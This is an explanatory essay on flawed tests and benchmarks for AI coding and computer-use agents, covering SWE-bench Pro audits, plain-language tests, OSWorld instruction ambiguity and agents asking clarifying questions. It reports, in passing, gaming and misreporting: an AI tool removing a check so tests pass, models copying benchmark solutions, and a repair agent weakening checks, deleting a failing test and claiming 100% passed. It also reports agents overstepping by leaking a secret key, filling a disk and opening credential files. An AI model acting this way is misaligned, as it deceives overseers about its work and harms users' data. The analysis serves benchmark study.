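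One of the false passes resembles the empty list. A geometry program wrongly reported an error about imaginary numbers when a setting was switched off. An AI tool changed the program to skip the check for imaginary numbers whenever the setting was off. The error disappeared, and the tests passed because none of them required the check to keep working. With the setting off, the program would now accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

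### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that people switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection of tasks from Scale AI. OpenAI withdrew this advice on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated screening flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

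OpenAI divides the flaws into four main types:

- The tests are too strict and require details of the solution that the description doesn't mention.
- The description leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably guess.
- The tests cover too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The description is misleading or contradicts the tests.

In February, OpenAI called the second type "wide tests", attributing the problem to the tests, but it now attributes the problem to the description. Both labels are reasonable, because correcting either the tests or the description would remove the mismatch.

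OpenAI did these audits itself, and it sells models that are ranked on these collections. But other people have found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after the February recommendation and argued against it. Its author had used Anthropic's Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and found many tests that barely checked the requested change. One task is to let people register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. A commenter who had checked the whole collection reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it doesn't include tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

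The reviewers disagree about how common such lenient tests are. The post lists them as a leading problem, but OpenAI's agents found too little coverage in only 4.1% of the collection, and its engineers found it in 9.4%. OpenAI's screening may have missed some, and Claude may have been too critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied the solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

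The audits probably exaggerate how badly programmers specify behaviour when they set out to do so. OpenAI notes that the original developers wrote their tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to define what any acceptable solution must do. A test that loads `get_annotation` by name was adequate for a project that had just added a function of that name. It became unfair when used to judge solutions by people or models that had not been told about the function. The checkers that researchers write for computer-use agents can be unfair in the same way, because they also have to judge solutions the researchers did not foresee.

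### Exact and wrong

One SWE-bench Pro task has a test that requires the wrong answer. The developers of a program called Flipt added an operation to check whether a value is missing from a list. They accidentally made it do the opposite, and wrote tests to match. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operation should return "true", but the test requires "false". The developers later corrected the mistake, but SWE-bench Pro kept the old test. According to the LessWrong post, a model that follows the task's instructions correctly will fail.

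No programming language could have prevented this. The test is valid code and has only one possible meaning, the opposite of what the developers wanted. With Barstow's oil-well equations, too, a programmer could follow all the rules and still write the wrong program.

But because the test is exact, any reader can compare it with the description and prove that the two conflict. Likewise, the output 1, 1, 3 is enough to prove that the Brown researchers' three properties do not define sorting. A counterexample to the sentence "the list must be sorted correctly" would be much harder to find, since every reader would silently fill in whatever is missing. Someone who finds a mistake in a test also has to correct it only once, because the corrected test will apply the same standard to every later version of the program.

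Someone still has to look for the mistake, and the person who wrote the test is poorly placed to find it because she already knows what she meant. In 2024, three reviewers per task failed to catch the flaws in SWE-bench Verified. Many were discovered only after models had attempted the tasks dozens of times and engineers had asked why solutions that looked correct kept failing. An ordinary user who wants an agent to tidy her contacts once won't have dozens of attempts to compare or engineers to investigate the failures.

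## Do plain-language tests work better than test scripts?

Much software testing involves no test code. A tester reads steps written in ordinary language, carries them out by hand and compares the screen with the expected results. Manual testing is still common because scripts need so much maintenance, according to *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025).

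### Steps for a human tester

For their experiment, Chevrot and colleagues had four professional testers write manual tests for three websites. One of these tests, for a site with classified ads, ends with the following steps:

| Step | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Enter the title "Nice camera" and the comment "Nice product", and click "Send" | A green bar with the text "Your comment has been approved" |
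| 8 | Look for the comment on the page | The comment appears with its title and the author's name, Blake Sullivan |
| 9 | Delete the comment "Nice camera by Blake Sullivant" | The comment list is empty |

The name in step 9 has a typo. A human tester will delete the right comment anyway, but a script that looked for this exact name would find nothing and fail. The last expected result, an empty list, is correct only if nobody else has commented on the camera. The test leaves out this condition, so a tester who finds an older comment has to decide whether the site is at fault. Chevrot and colleagues avoided this problem by running each test on a fresh copy of the site. They also made sure every test included the data it needed, such as passwords.

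Researchers call common defects in tests "test smells". *Manual Tests Do Smell! Cataloging and Identifying Natural Language Test Smells* (2023) describes eight kinds and reports 447 occurrences in manual tests for the Ubuntu operating system and other software. The kinds include ambiguous steps, steps that combine several actions, and preconditions placed among the steps. For example, a requirement to disconnect from the internet is of little use to a tester who reaches it halfway through the test. Unwritten preconditions are harder to count, because a reader has to know the program to notice that they are missing.

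Some steps have no expected result. *A Catalog of Transformations to Remove Smells From Natural Language Tests* (2024) gives an example from an Ubuntu test of a Facebook feature. In step 6, the tester clicks a message and some extra elements should disappear. In step 7, she clicks it again, but the test doesn't specify what should happen. She might expect the elements to come back, but she can't tell whether the test fails if they don't.

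*An Empirical Study of Gemini 3 for Detecting Natural Language Test Smells in Manual Test Cases* (2026) gives Gemini 3 a list of warning signs for ambiguous steps, including "open any", "as expected" and "properly". But "open any" can be useful when any document will do, because testers who each open a different one will cover more cases than a script that always opens the same one. "Works properly" is worse because it leaves the tester to decide what correct behaviour is, which the test should specify.

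### Sentences bound to code

Behaviour-driven development, which Dan North introduced in 2006, tries to make plain-language tests run automatically. People describe the program's behaviour in short scenarios, and programmers write code for each sentence. "Given" introduces the starting situation, "When" the action and "Then" the expected result. This scenario is adapted from an example in *PICKLES* (2026):

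```
Given the account has a balance of 100 euros
When the customer withdraws 20 euros
Then the account has a balance of 80 euros
```

A programmer could bind the three sentences to code as follows, using a Python tool called Behave:

```
@given("the account has a balance of {amount:d} euros")
def set_balance(context, amount):
    context.account = Account(balance=amount)

@when("the customer withdraws {amount:d} euros")
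def withdraw(context, amount):
    context.account.withdraw(amount)

@then("the account has a balance of {amount:d} euros")
def check_balance(context, amount):
    assert context.account.balance == amount
```

Behave looks for the pattern that fits each sentence, with `{amount:d}` standing for any whole number, and runs the function below it. Anyone can add a scenario with different amounts without writing more code. But a scenario that begins "When the customer takes out 20 euros" won't run until a programmer adds a pattern for that wording. Users of early natural-language systems had the same difficulty.

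The three keywords mainly help the reader. According to *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026), they have no meaning for the implementation, and an asterisk could replace each one. Behave uses them to distinguish the first sentence from the last, but Cucumber, a better-known tool, ignores them when it looks for the matching code. In Cucumber, both sentences would have to share one function. If that function sets the balance, the last line would set it to 80 euros, and the test would pass even if the machine had deducted nothing. Someone reading only the scenario couldn't detect this.

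There is little direct evidence on how well non-programmers read or write such scenarios. *Bridging Behavior and Implementation* (2026) summarises a survey of 75 practitioners from 26 countries, who reported that the method helps teams describe requirements in the terms of their own field. In a separate study, interviews with 42 members of development teams suggested that it can improve collaboration and reduce ambiguity. However, developers reported a learning curve and higher costs, and large collections of scenarios became hard to search and update. These are the opinions of people who use the method, and they don't show how well non-programmers understand the scenarios.

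The evidence about writing is less encouraging. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) reports that non-technical staff at the software company Dassault Systèmes resisted the method, partly because they had to use its fixed syntax. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that scenarios are often ambiguous because they are imprecise. It adds that writing a good one takes knowledge of both the business and the software, and that people often cover only the case where everything goes well. The cash machine scenario, for example, leaves out what should happen when the account holds only 10 euros.

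### Giving the steps to an agent

When an agent carries out plain-language steps directly, no programmer has to write code for each sentence. Salva and Taguelmimt studied how far the results can be trusted. They call a test unsound if it would reject at least one correct program. (Barr and colleagues would call such a test incomplete, because they use "sound" for an oracle that never accepts wrong work.) Plain-language tests are inherently unsound in this sense. The agent may interpret an ambiguous step differently from the person who wrote it, make mistakes or invent steps, so there is always a chance that a correct program will fail.

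To limit the damage, Salva and Taguelmimt add two checks to each step that operates the program:

- *Readiness* checks that the screen contains what the step needs. For "Click the link 'Sign in'", there must be a link or button with that name.
- *Observe* checks that the screen has changed and that the agent reports having completed the step.

If either check fails, the verdict is "inconclusive". The test fails only if the agent completes all the steps and then finds an assertion false. This distinguishes an agent that got lost from a program that did something wrong.

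For 12 common sentence forms, the software can check readiness and assertions with a fixed logical formula. It accepts a "yes" from the formula, but a language model makes the final decision after a "no". This helps prevent false fails because the model can overrule a wrong "no", but it allows false passes when the model overrules a correct one.

The *observe* check can also miss mistakes, because clicking the wrong link changes the screen too. Some models reported success after such mistakes, and a later assertion failed because the agent was on the wrong page.

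Salva and Taguelmimt also estimate how consistent a test's verdicts will be without running it many times. They first measure the probability *p* that a model does a given type of work correctly, such as evaluating assertions. The standard deviation σ and the consistency score are then

σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), score = 1 − 2σ

A model that is right half the time scores 0. One that is right 98% of the time scores 0.72, and so does one that is right only 2% of the time, because it is wrong just as predictably. Anything a formula confirms scores 1. The score for a step that operates the program is its readiness score multiplied by its action score, and the score for the whole test is the average over all its steps and assertions. This average can hide a serious weakness. If nine steps score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the test scores 0.9, although its verdict may depend entirely on the tenth.

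The main experiment covered eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Each model ran 16 website tests and 29 tests that contained only an assertion, repeating each test 20 times. The table gives the standard deviations, and a lower value means more consistent results.

| Model | Readiness | Operating the site | Assertions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
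| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.132 | At least 98% on everything |
| Devstral 24B | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.324 | At least 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.213 | Unable to do it | 0.286 | At least 80% on the rest |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.192 | 0.084 | 0.388 | At least 80% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.147 | 0.410 | 0.363 | Below 80% on some work |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.280 | 0.372 | 0.466 | Below 80% on some work |
| Mistral 7B | 0.154 | 0.421 | 0.393 | Below 80% on some work |
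| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.348 | 0.158 | 0.431 | Below 80% on some work |

Among models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, larger ones were not always more consistent at operating websites. Qwen 2.5 7B was more consistent than Devstral, which is over three times as large. Models also failed because a page was too long for them or the software did not preserve the structure of tables.

In a second experiment with three of the models, estimated and observed consistency differed by an average of 2% for Llama and Qwen 3, but by 30% for Mistral Nemo.

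Only Llama exceeded 93.32% on all three types of work. Salva and Taguelmimt chose this threshold because many industries treat it as the minimum acceptable quality, but it is low for a test with many steps. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 93.32% of the time, the agent will complete all ten only about half the time. At 98% per step, it will complete them about 82% of the time.

All eight models are small by current standards, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Salva and Taguelmimt chose models that a company can run on its own server to keep its data confidential. Larger models may be more consistent. In *ARIA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran six tests of a car's infotainment system five times each. Some runs ended in an error without a verdict, but no test got conflicting verdicts. But that is only 30 runs, and a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

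### False fails and false passes

Salva and Taguelmimt's websites were supposed to work correctly, although some of the assertions were deliberately false. Chevrot and colleagues measured both kinds of wrong verdict, using 62 tests that should pass and 51 that should fail. They made the 51 by changing some of the 62 to require something the site didn't have, such as a "Cancel" button for the agent to click. They tried a simple agent, SeeAct-ATA, and a more elaborate one, PinATA, which uses separate components to plan, act and check the results.

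| Agent and model | False fails, as a share of tests that should pass | False passes, as a share of tests that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct-ATA with GPT-4o | 41% | 52% |
| PinATA with GPT-4o | 43% | 12% |
| PinATA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 6% |
| PinATA with Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44% | 15% |

PinATA missed few faults but failed about half of the tests that should have passed. If five tests out of 100 should fail, PinATA would report about 45 failures at the rates measured with GPT-4o, and only four of them would be real. PinATA can also be right to fail a test but for the wrong reason. In 11% of the cases where PinATA with GPT-4o correctly failed a test, it stopped at a different step from the human tester.

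PinATA got the wrong result on the same 26 tests with all three models, but only four of these errors came from checking an assertion. More often, the agent couldn't do what the step required, such as open a second browser tab, or couldn't see a pop-up window. In one test, the agent entered "Rochester" all at once, but the site suggests "Rochester (Pennsylvania)" only if the user types the word letter by letter. A human tester would do that without thinking, so the test's author had no reason to mention it.

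Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents test 100 web apps that an AI tool had built. People had written 1,750 checks for these apps, 448 of which reveal real faults. When agents received these checks, an average of 39% of the faults that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported were false alarms, and GPT-5.1 missed about 37% of the real faults. The agents sometimes mistook a slow page for a broken one and tended to pass a check when they saw no clear evidence of a fault. The agents did much worse when they had to write the checks themselves. They left out over 30% of what the human-written checks covered, especially requirements that the app's description only implied, such as not letting two people book the same room at the same time.

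*WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results with an older model, GPT-4.1. Its agent splits a test into steps and turns each expected result into code that compares data from several screens. After adding a camera to a shopping cart, for example, it checks that the earlier items are still there and that the total has risen by the price of the camera. The researchers planted one fault for each of 100 tests of four web apps. Of the faults WebTestPilot reported, 4% were false alarms, and it missed 4% of the real ones. On the same tests, 74% of the faults PinATA reported were false alarms, and it missed 31% of the real ones.

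The difference suggests that how an agent checks a result can matter more than which model it uses. However, the same team designed WebTestPilot and the tests, and excluded crashes and purely cosmetic faults. False alarms would also make up a larger share of the reports on software that mostly works. If only five of 100 tests had a real fault and WebTestPilot raised about four false alarms, nearly half its reports would be wrong.

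Agents now seem to have more trouble recognising faults than finding the right part of a program. In *GUITestScape* (2026), agents look for faults without written steps. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra reached the faulty part of the program about 95% of the time, but recognised fewer than two-thirds of the faults.

### After a redesign

The main argument for plain-language tests is that they need less repair. Teoh and colleagues tested this by checking whether each method could still find the same controls after a website changed. Some changes were real ones at Amazon and the US Postal Service, and the rest were artificial changes to another app. WebTestPilot, the plain-language method, succeeded in 39 of 40 cases. Scripts succeeded in 29 to 33, depending on how they identified the controls. That is a clear advantage, but the scripts still found most of the controls, and the comparison doesn't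 measure whether the tests' verdicts were right.

A company could also keep its scripts and have an AI agent repair them. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes replaced a strict check with one that almost any program would pass. In another case, after several failed attempts to repair a test, the agent deleted it and reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. According to the paper, this happened because the agent had no reliable information about what the tests were for. A plain-language sentence such as "the comment is visible" records some of that purpose, which is useful even if a script does the checking.

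When a test script fails, a programmer can see which line failed and can usually tell whether the button has moved or the program is broken. When an agent reports a failure, somebody has to find out whether the program, the agent or the wording is at fault. Teoh and colleagues showed five models the same screenshot of a shopping cart ten times each, asked whether the cart contained only one item, and got seven distinct answers. The word "item" is ambiguous, because two copies of the same book could count as one item or two. Human testers can also disagree about this, but they can ask the test's author what she meant and remember the answer. A test may also start failing when a company switches to a new model, even though nobody has changed the test or the program.

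## What happens when a computer-use agent gets an incomplete instruction?

A plain-language test usually includes an expected result for each step. But someone who wants help with her slides will probably type a sentence and leave the agent to work out the steps and the result. OSWorld, a popular benchmark for computer-use agents, consists of 361 requests like this.

The computers in these tasks run Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and mostly free programs such as LibreOffice. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and another is to fill the background of an image with green. The students who first tried the tasks took a median of about two minutes per task. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent is supposed to report this.

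At Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, one reviewer examined every task in the collection and a second gave an opinion on a random sample. They were surprised by how often the hardest part of a task, by far, seemed to be working out what the instruction meant.

### Four ways to align a text box

One of their examples begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right" and continues with slide 4, to the center, and slide 5, to the left. "Align" could refer to the text inside the box or to the box itself. On two of the slides, the designer has also combined several text boxes into a group, which behaves like a single object when clicked. An agent therefore has at least four options on those slides.

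| What the agent aligns | What happens on the slide |
|---|---|
| The text in the top box | The text moves inside one box, and all the boxes stay where they are |
| The text in every box of the group | The text moves inside all of them |
| The top box | One box moves away from the others |
| The whole group | All the boxes move together |

One reviewer thought the instruction was too ambiguous to use. The other thought the best guess was to align the text in the top box only, which is what the checker requires. The reviewers found that people who knew more about the usual standards for slides, images or code were less likely to consider an instruction hopelessly ambiguous.

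An agent that has learned these conventions will often guess right, but the person giving the instruction may not know them. She might say "align" because she wants the box on the right-hand side of the slide. She also can't see that two boxes belong to a group until she clicks on them, so she wouldn't mention it even if she worded the instruction carefully.

Other instructions are unclear about whether the agent should do anything. In one, a user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" Taken literally, this is a request for advice, but an agent that only gives advice will fail. Another task refers to the "IMDB Top 30 list" of films, but the reviewers couldn't find a matching list.

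### How many of the instructions are ambiguous?

People completed 72% of the original OSWorld tasks. Epoch AI infers that ambiguity affects no more than 28% of them, but this doesn't follow, because people can also guess an ambiguous task correctly. Suppose a share *a* of the tasks is ambiguous, and people choose the wrong reading of these tasks with probability *w*. The share of tasks that people fail because of ambiguity is then *a* × *w*, and the 72% only implies that

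*a* × *w* ≤ 0.28

Up to 56% of the tasks could be ambiguous if people choose the wrong reading half the time, and all of them could be if people choose it a quarter of the time.

The real figure could also be well below 28%. Epoch AI notes that nobody has analysed why the students failed, and suggests that some lacked motivation and some tasks were invalid. The students also worked with the original 2024 instructions, most of which the OSWorld team revised in July 2025. The team has changed about 10% since then.

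The best agents now score higher than the students did. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies results from the OSWorld team, showed a top score of 90.2% in August, and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5. So these agents must interpret nearly every sentence acceptably, but they may not do as well with a stranger's requests. OSWorld's tasks have been public since 2024, and a model can learn from them what "align" means in OSWorld without getting better at working out what a particular user means by it.

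### Rewriting the instructions

Researchers can use *OSWorld* to measure how much unclear instructions hurt performance, because they can rewrite a task's instruction and leave everything else unchanged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* used GPT-5 to rewrite the instructions for all 361 tasks. GPT-5 received the original instruction, a screenshot and the checker's code, and had to add any detail that the checker tested but the instruction left unclear, without turning the instruction into a list of steps.

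In two other conditions, the agents worked from the original instructions but could try again up to five times after a failure. In one, they learned only that they had failed, while in the other, an AI model that played the user and had inside knowledge of the task also told them what was wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in all three of its runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
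|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after "you failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 gained 12.2 percentage points from the clarified instructions and Claude gained 6.1. Kimi's gain of 2.5 points could be due to chance, although it succeeded in significantly more individual runs. Trying again helped Kimi much more, so many of its failures probably had little to do with the wording.

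Feedback helped all three agents most, and some examples show why it can be better than a careful instruction. When a user asked GPT-5 to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", it changed the default for the open document, and the simulated user explained that she meant all future documents. When another asked for a "note" on a slide, Kimi added a comment, then learned that the user wanted speaker notes. People who write such requests may not realise that the program offers two kinds of default or two kinds of note, but they can more easily spot the problem once they see the wrong one. However, the simulated user always knew when an attempt had failed, while a real user would have to notice the mistake before giving feedback.

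The gain from clarified instructions is harder to interpret because GPT-5 had access to the checker's code when it wrote them. Some of its additions do more than remove ambiguity. For example, one task is to add an entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using information from Google Scholar. The clarified version lists the six columns to fill in and explains how to choose the values, which the original leaves open. It also gives the web address of LeCun's profile, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Success on this task rose from 0% to 100%, but we can't tell how much of the gain was due to the address.

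Other additions compensate for a faulty checker. One user unambiguously asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the checker accepts only a document with exactly three entries. Agents that listed five failed every time. When the clarified instruction changed the number to three, they passed every time.

GPT-5 also made mistakes. A confusing name in one checker's code led it to turn a request to brighten a picture into one to darken it. The researchers corrected 25 of the clarified instructions because 20 had become impossible and five had become too easy.

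The gains therefore mostly measure how much better agents do when users know all their requirements in advance and write them down, though some of the improvement comes from adapting to faulty checkers. Few real users would manage to specify a task so completely. They don't have to satisfy a checker, since what they want determines whether the result is right, but they also have no file in which to look up their requirements.

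Much of the unreliability remains even when instructions are clearer. In another part of the study, the researchers changed only cosmetic details, such as the wallpaper, icons and cursor size. The share of tasks that Claude solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, nearly as much as it had risen with clarified instructions.

### Requests from older people

OSWorld's instructions come from its developers and from sources such as forums and tutorials. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 28 people in China, aged 59 to 84, who might benefit from an agent, and asked what they would like it to do on their phones. The interviews produced 249 usable requests involving 20 apps.

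Zhan and colleagues classify only 17.7% of the requests as clear and explicit. The largest group, 38.2%, leaves out necessary information. Another 19.3% are indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", which describes a problem without mentioning the volume setting. In 12.9%, the meaning depends on what is on the screen, as in "Add this number to the blacklist". The remaining 12.0% contain hesitations or corrections.

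A comparison set of researcher-written phone tasks contained no indirect requests, unclear references or corrections. This doesn't show that age explains the difference, because Zhan and colleagues didn't interview younger people. People of any age might say "this number" to a phone, while a researcher writing a test is likely to type out the number.

No agent or model completed more than half of the 249 tasks. To find out how much wording mattered, Zhan and colleagues had 100 of the requests rewritten as short, direct commands and tested two systems on both versions. The rewrites were supposed to preserve each request's meaning and, unlike those in the OSWorld experiment, were not tailored to a checker's code.

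| Type of request | Tasks | AutoGLM, original | AutoGLM, rewritten | Qwen3-VL-Flash, original | Qwen3-VL-Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Hesitation or correction | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Indirect | 19 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Unclear reference | 13 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Missing information | 38 | 16 | 23 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 61 | 23 | 46 |

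With the rewritten requests, AutoGLM, an agent built for phones, completed 24 more tasks, and Qwen3-VL-Flash, a general model, completed 23 more. Each gain is about twice the largest gain from clarified instructions in the OSWorld experiment, but these two systems are weaker than the ones tested there, and the scores are based on single attempts.

The rewriting must have done more than fill gaps, because it also helped with requests that were already clear. With the original wording, both systems did worse on the clear requests than on those with missing information, possibly because the clear ones involved harder tasks. Someone also had to decide what each request meant before rewriting it, and the researchers, not the people they had interviewed, checked the results.

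AutoGLM failed 63 of the 130 tasks it attempted in live apps. Zhan and colleagues examined each failure and attribute 57.1% of them to misunderstanding what the person wanted or what the phone could do. In some cases AutoGLM treated a complaint as a general question, much as an agent might answer "What should I do?" with advice. They attribute another third to poor planning, such as repeating a completed step, and only 3.2% to misplaced taps and similar slips. An agent may therefore operate a phone competently and still be of little use to someone who describes problems instead of giving commands.

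### Missing goals, context and constraints

In both experiments, the rewriting could change several things at once, but AM-Bench tests them separately. Huang and colleagues wrote a complete instruction for each of 48 tasks, then made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each with four harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and return the results. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The agents used software tools such as "read the sales data" instead of clicking on a screen, so the results may not fully apply to graphical interfaces.

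The evaluation judged every run against the complete version. A run counted as completed if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the rules in the complete version. Nobody answered the agents' questions. The last column is an estimate of how many runs would have been both completed and compliant if somebody had answered them.

| Instruction | Completed | Compliant | Both | Both, with answers (estimate) |
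|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Making the goal ambiguous or leaving it out reduced completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points. Much of this drop was unavoidable. In one task, the complete instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and hardly anyone would answer that with a line count. The version without a goal only says where the file is and what the agent must not do with it. The only sensible response is to ask what the user wants, which counts as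 not completing the task.

Unclear context also reduced completion. In a task about a sales report, for example, the complete instruction identifies the right data source, while the ambiguous one mentions "available task sources". Agents used about 62% more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, when the context was unclear. Huang and colleagues think this was partly because the agents had to find and compare possible sources.

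Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance by 73.0 points. Broken constraints are harder for a user to notice than a misunderstood goal. She will probably notice if she hasn't got what she wanted, but she can't tell from a correct result whether the agent broke a rule along the way.

A good score with complete instructions is also a poor predictor of how well a model handles incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five when something was unclear or missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best on average in those cases.

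### Breaking a rule nobody stated

Whether an agent is at fault for breaking a rule depends on what it could have known. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the agent must find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete instruction forbids opening protected profiles or "validation packets", and the packet's description warns that it contains credentials. The version without constraints omits both the ban and the warning, and its request tells the agent to use any validation material that "appears useful". An agent that opens the packet has then done what the user asked, but the evaluation counts this as a violation.

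This may not be an isolated case, because GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete instructions under guidelines that allowed it to add this kind of encouragement when it removed the constraints. Without stated constraints, agents completed more than three-quarters of their 2,880 runs, and broke a hidden rule in every one of them. Five different models did this, so the most likely explanation is that the instructions gave them no reason to behave differently.

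The ambiguous version of the meeting task is a harder case. Its instructions forbid retrieving clearly secret material but describe the validation packet as "used to complete the final submission". An agent could reasonably open the packet, though a cautious one might ask first because the warning shows that some material is off limits.

Agents can't assume that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the same research group as OSWorld, describes an agent that uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a file containing a secret key. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. Nobody had told the agents not to do these things, but nearly every user would object to them, and a competent human assistant wouldn't need to be told.

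It seems fair to fault an agent for breaking a rule if it could have learned the rule from the instruction, what it saw on the computer, or general knowledge about what people object to. The cases of the secret key and the full disk meet this standard. The case of the validation packet in the version without constraints doesn't, unless the packet's name alone should have made the agent suspicious.

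Opening a user's protected files does the same harm whether or not the agent is to blame. AM-Bench's compliance figures are therefore a useful warning, even if they are an unfair way to grade agents. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may access, then the result they want, and then the files or sources to use. This works for rules the user can think of, but a user who has never heard of validation packets won't forbid an agent to open them.

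### How often agents ask

Huang and colleagues estimated the value of questions by looking at the runs in which an agent asked for information or permission. They replaced the outcome of each of these runs with the average outcome for the same task, model and harness when the instruction was complete. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, asks a question in another 30% that fail, and succeeds 80% of the time when it has a complete instruction. Its estimated success rate with answers is

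0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.34

The estimate optimistically assumes that the user's answer supplies everything that was missing. Even so, answers would have raised success by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing, compared with 24.1 points when the goal was. Agents evidently didn't ask much about constraints. When no constraints were stated, every run without answers failed, so the gain comes entirely from runs in which the agent asked a question. If those runs were otherwise typical, agents asked in only about 4% of cases.

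This isn't surprising, because an agent can tell when an instruction has no goal, but an instruction with no list of prohibitions looks complete.

How often an agent asks also depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. With the same models, agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. On average, agents in NullClaw were 2.3 points less successful than those in the Codex harness when nobody answered their questions, but an estimated 6.4 points more successful when they got answers.

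*OSWORLD 2.0* directly tests whether an agent asks questions, using an AI model to play a user who can answer them. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim, which involves collecting receipts from emails and a bank account, finding the employee's details in an old report, and reacting to a new email that arrives while it works. The evidence contains an inconsistency that only the user can explain, so the agent should ask about it before submitting the claim.

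When the test appeared in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. On average, it earned 54.8% of the available points for partial results. The paper lists guessing instead of asking the user as one of the main reasons for failure, along with forgetting constraints, missing new information and not checking the result.

The scores don't show how much guessing contributed. Only six of the 108 tasks are labeled as ones where the agent should ask the user. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the points on those six and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%, while both earned about 49% across all the tasks. With so few tasks, these differences mean little, and they don't suggest that asking is much harder than the rest of the work.

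Agents have improved since then. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 32.0% of tasks fully completed. Anthropic reports 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it modified the tasks and the grading. Most of the newer figures come from the models' developers and use a later version of the test than the June results. The official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). These overall scores don't measure whether the newer agents ask more often or just guess better.

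### When to ask, guess or stop

An agent that asked about every gap would be useless, since even a request to duplicate two slides leaves open where the copies should go. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to guess right and how much harm a wrong guess would do. If *p* is the probability of guessing right, *L* is the cost of a wrong guess and *q* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

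(1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*

Suppose the agent is 90% sure what the user means, and answering a question would take her one minute. If a wrong guess sets the wrong default font, she might need three minutes to notice and correct it. Guessing would then take an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 minutes of her time, less than answering a question, so the agent should guess. If a wrong guess emails the wrong invoice to a customer, sorting out the confusion could take an hour. Guessing would then take an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the agent should ask.

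The rule also shows why agents rarely ask about missing constraints. An agent that doesn't know a file is off limits will estimate *p* at nearly 1, so it won't ask. A better estimate of *L* would help more than a better estimate of *p*, because an agent can often tell that an action would expose private data, cost money or be impossible to undo, even if it can't tell whether the user has a rule about it.

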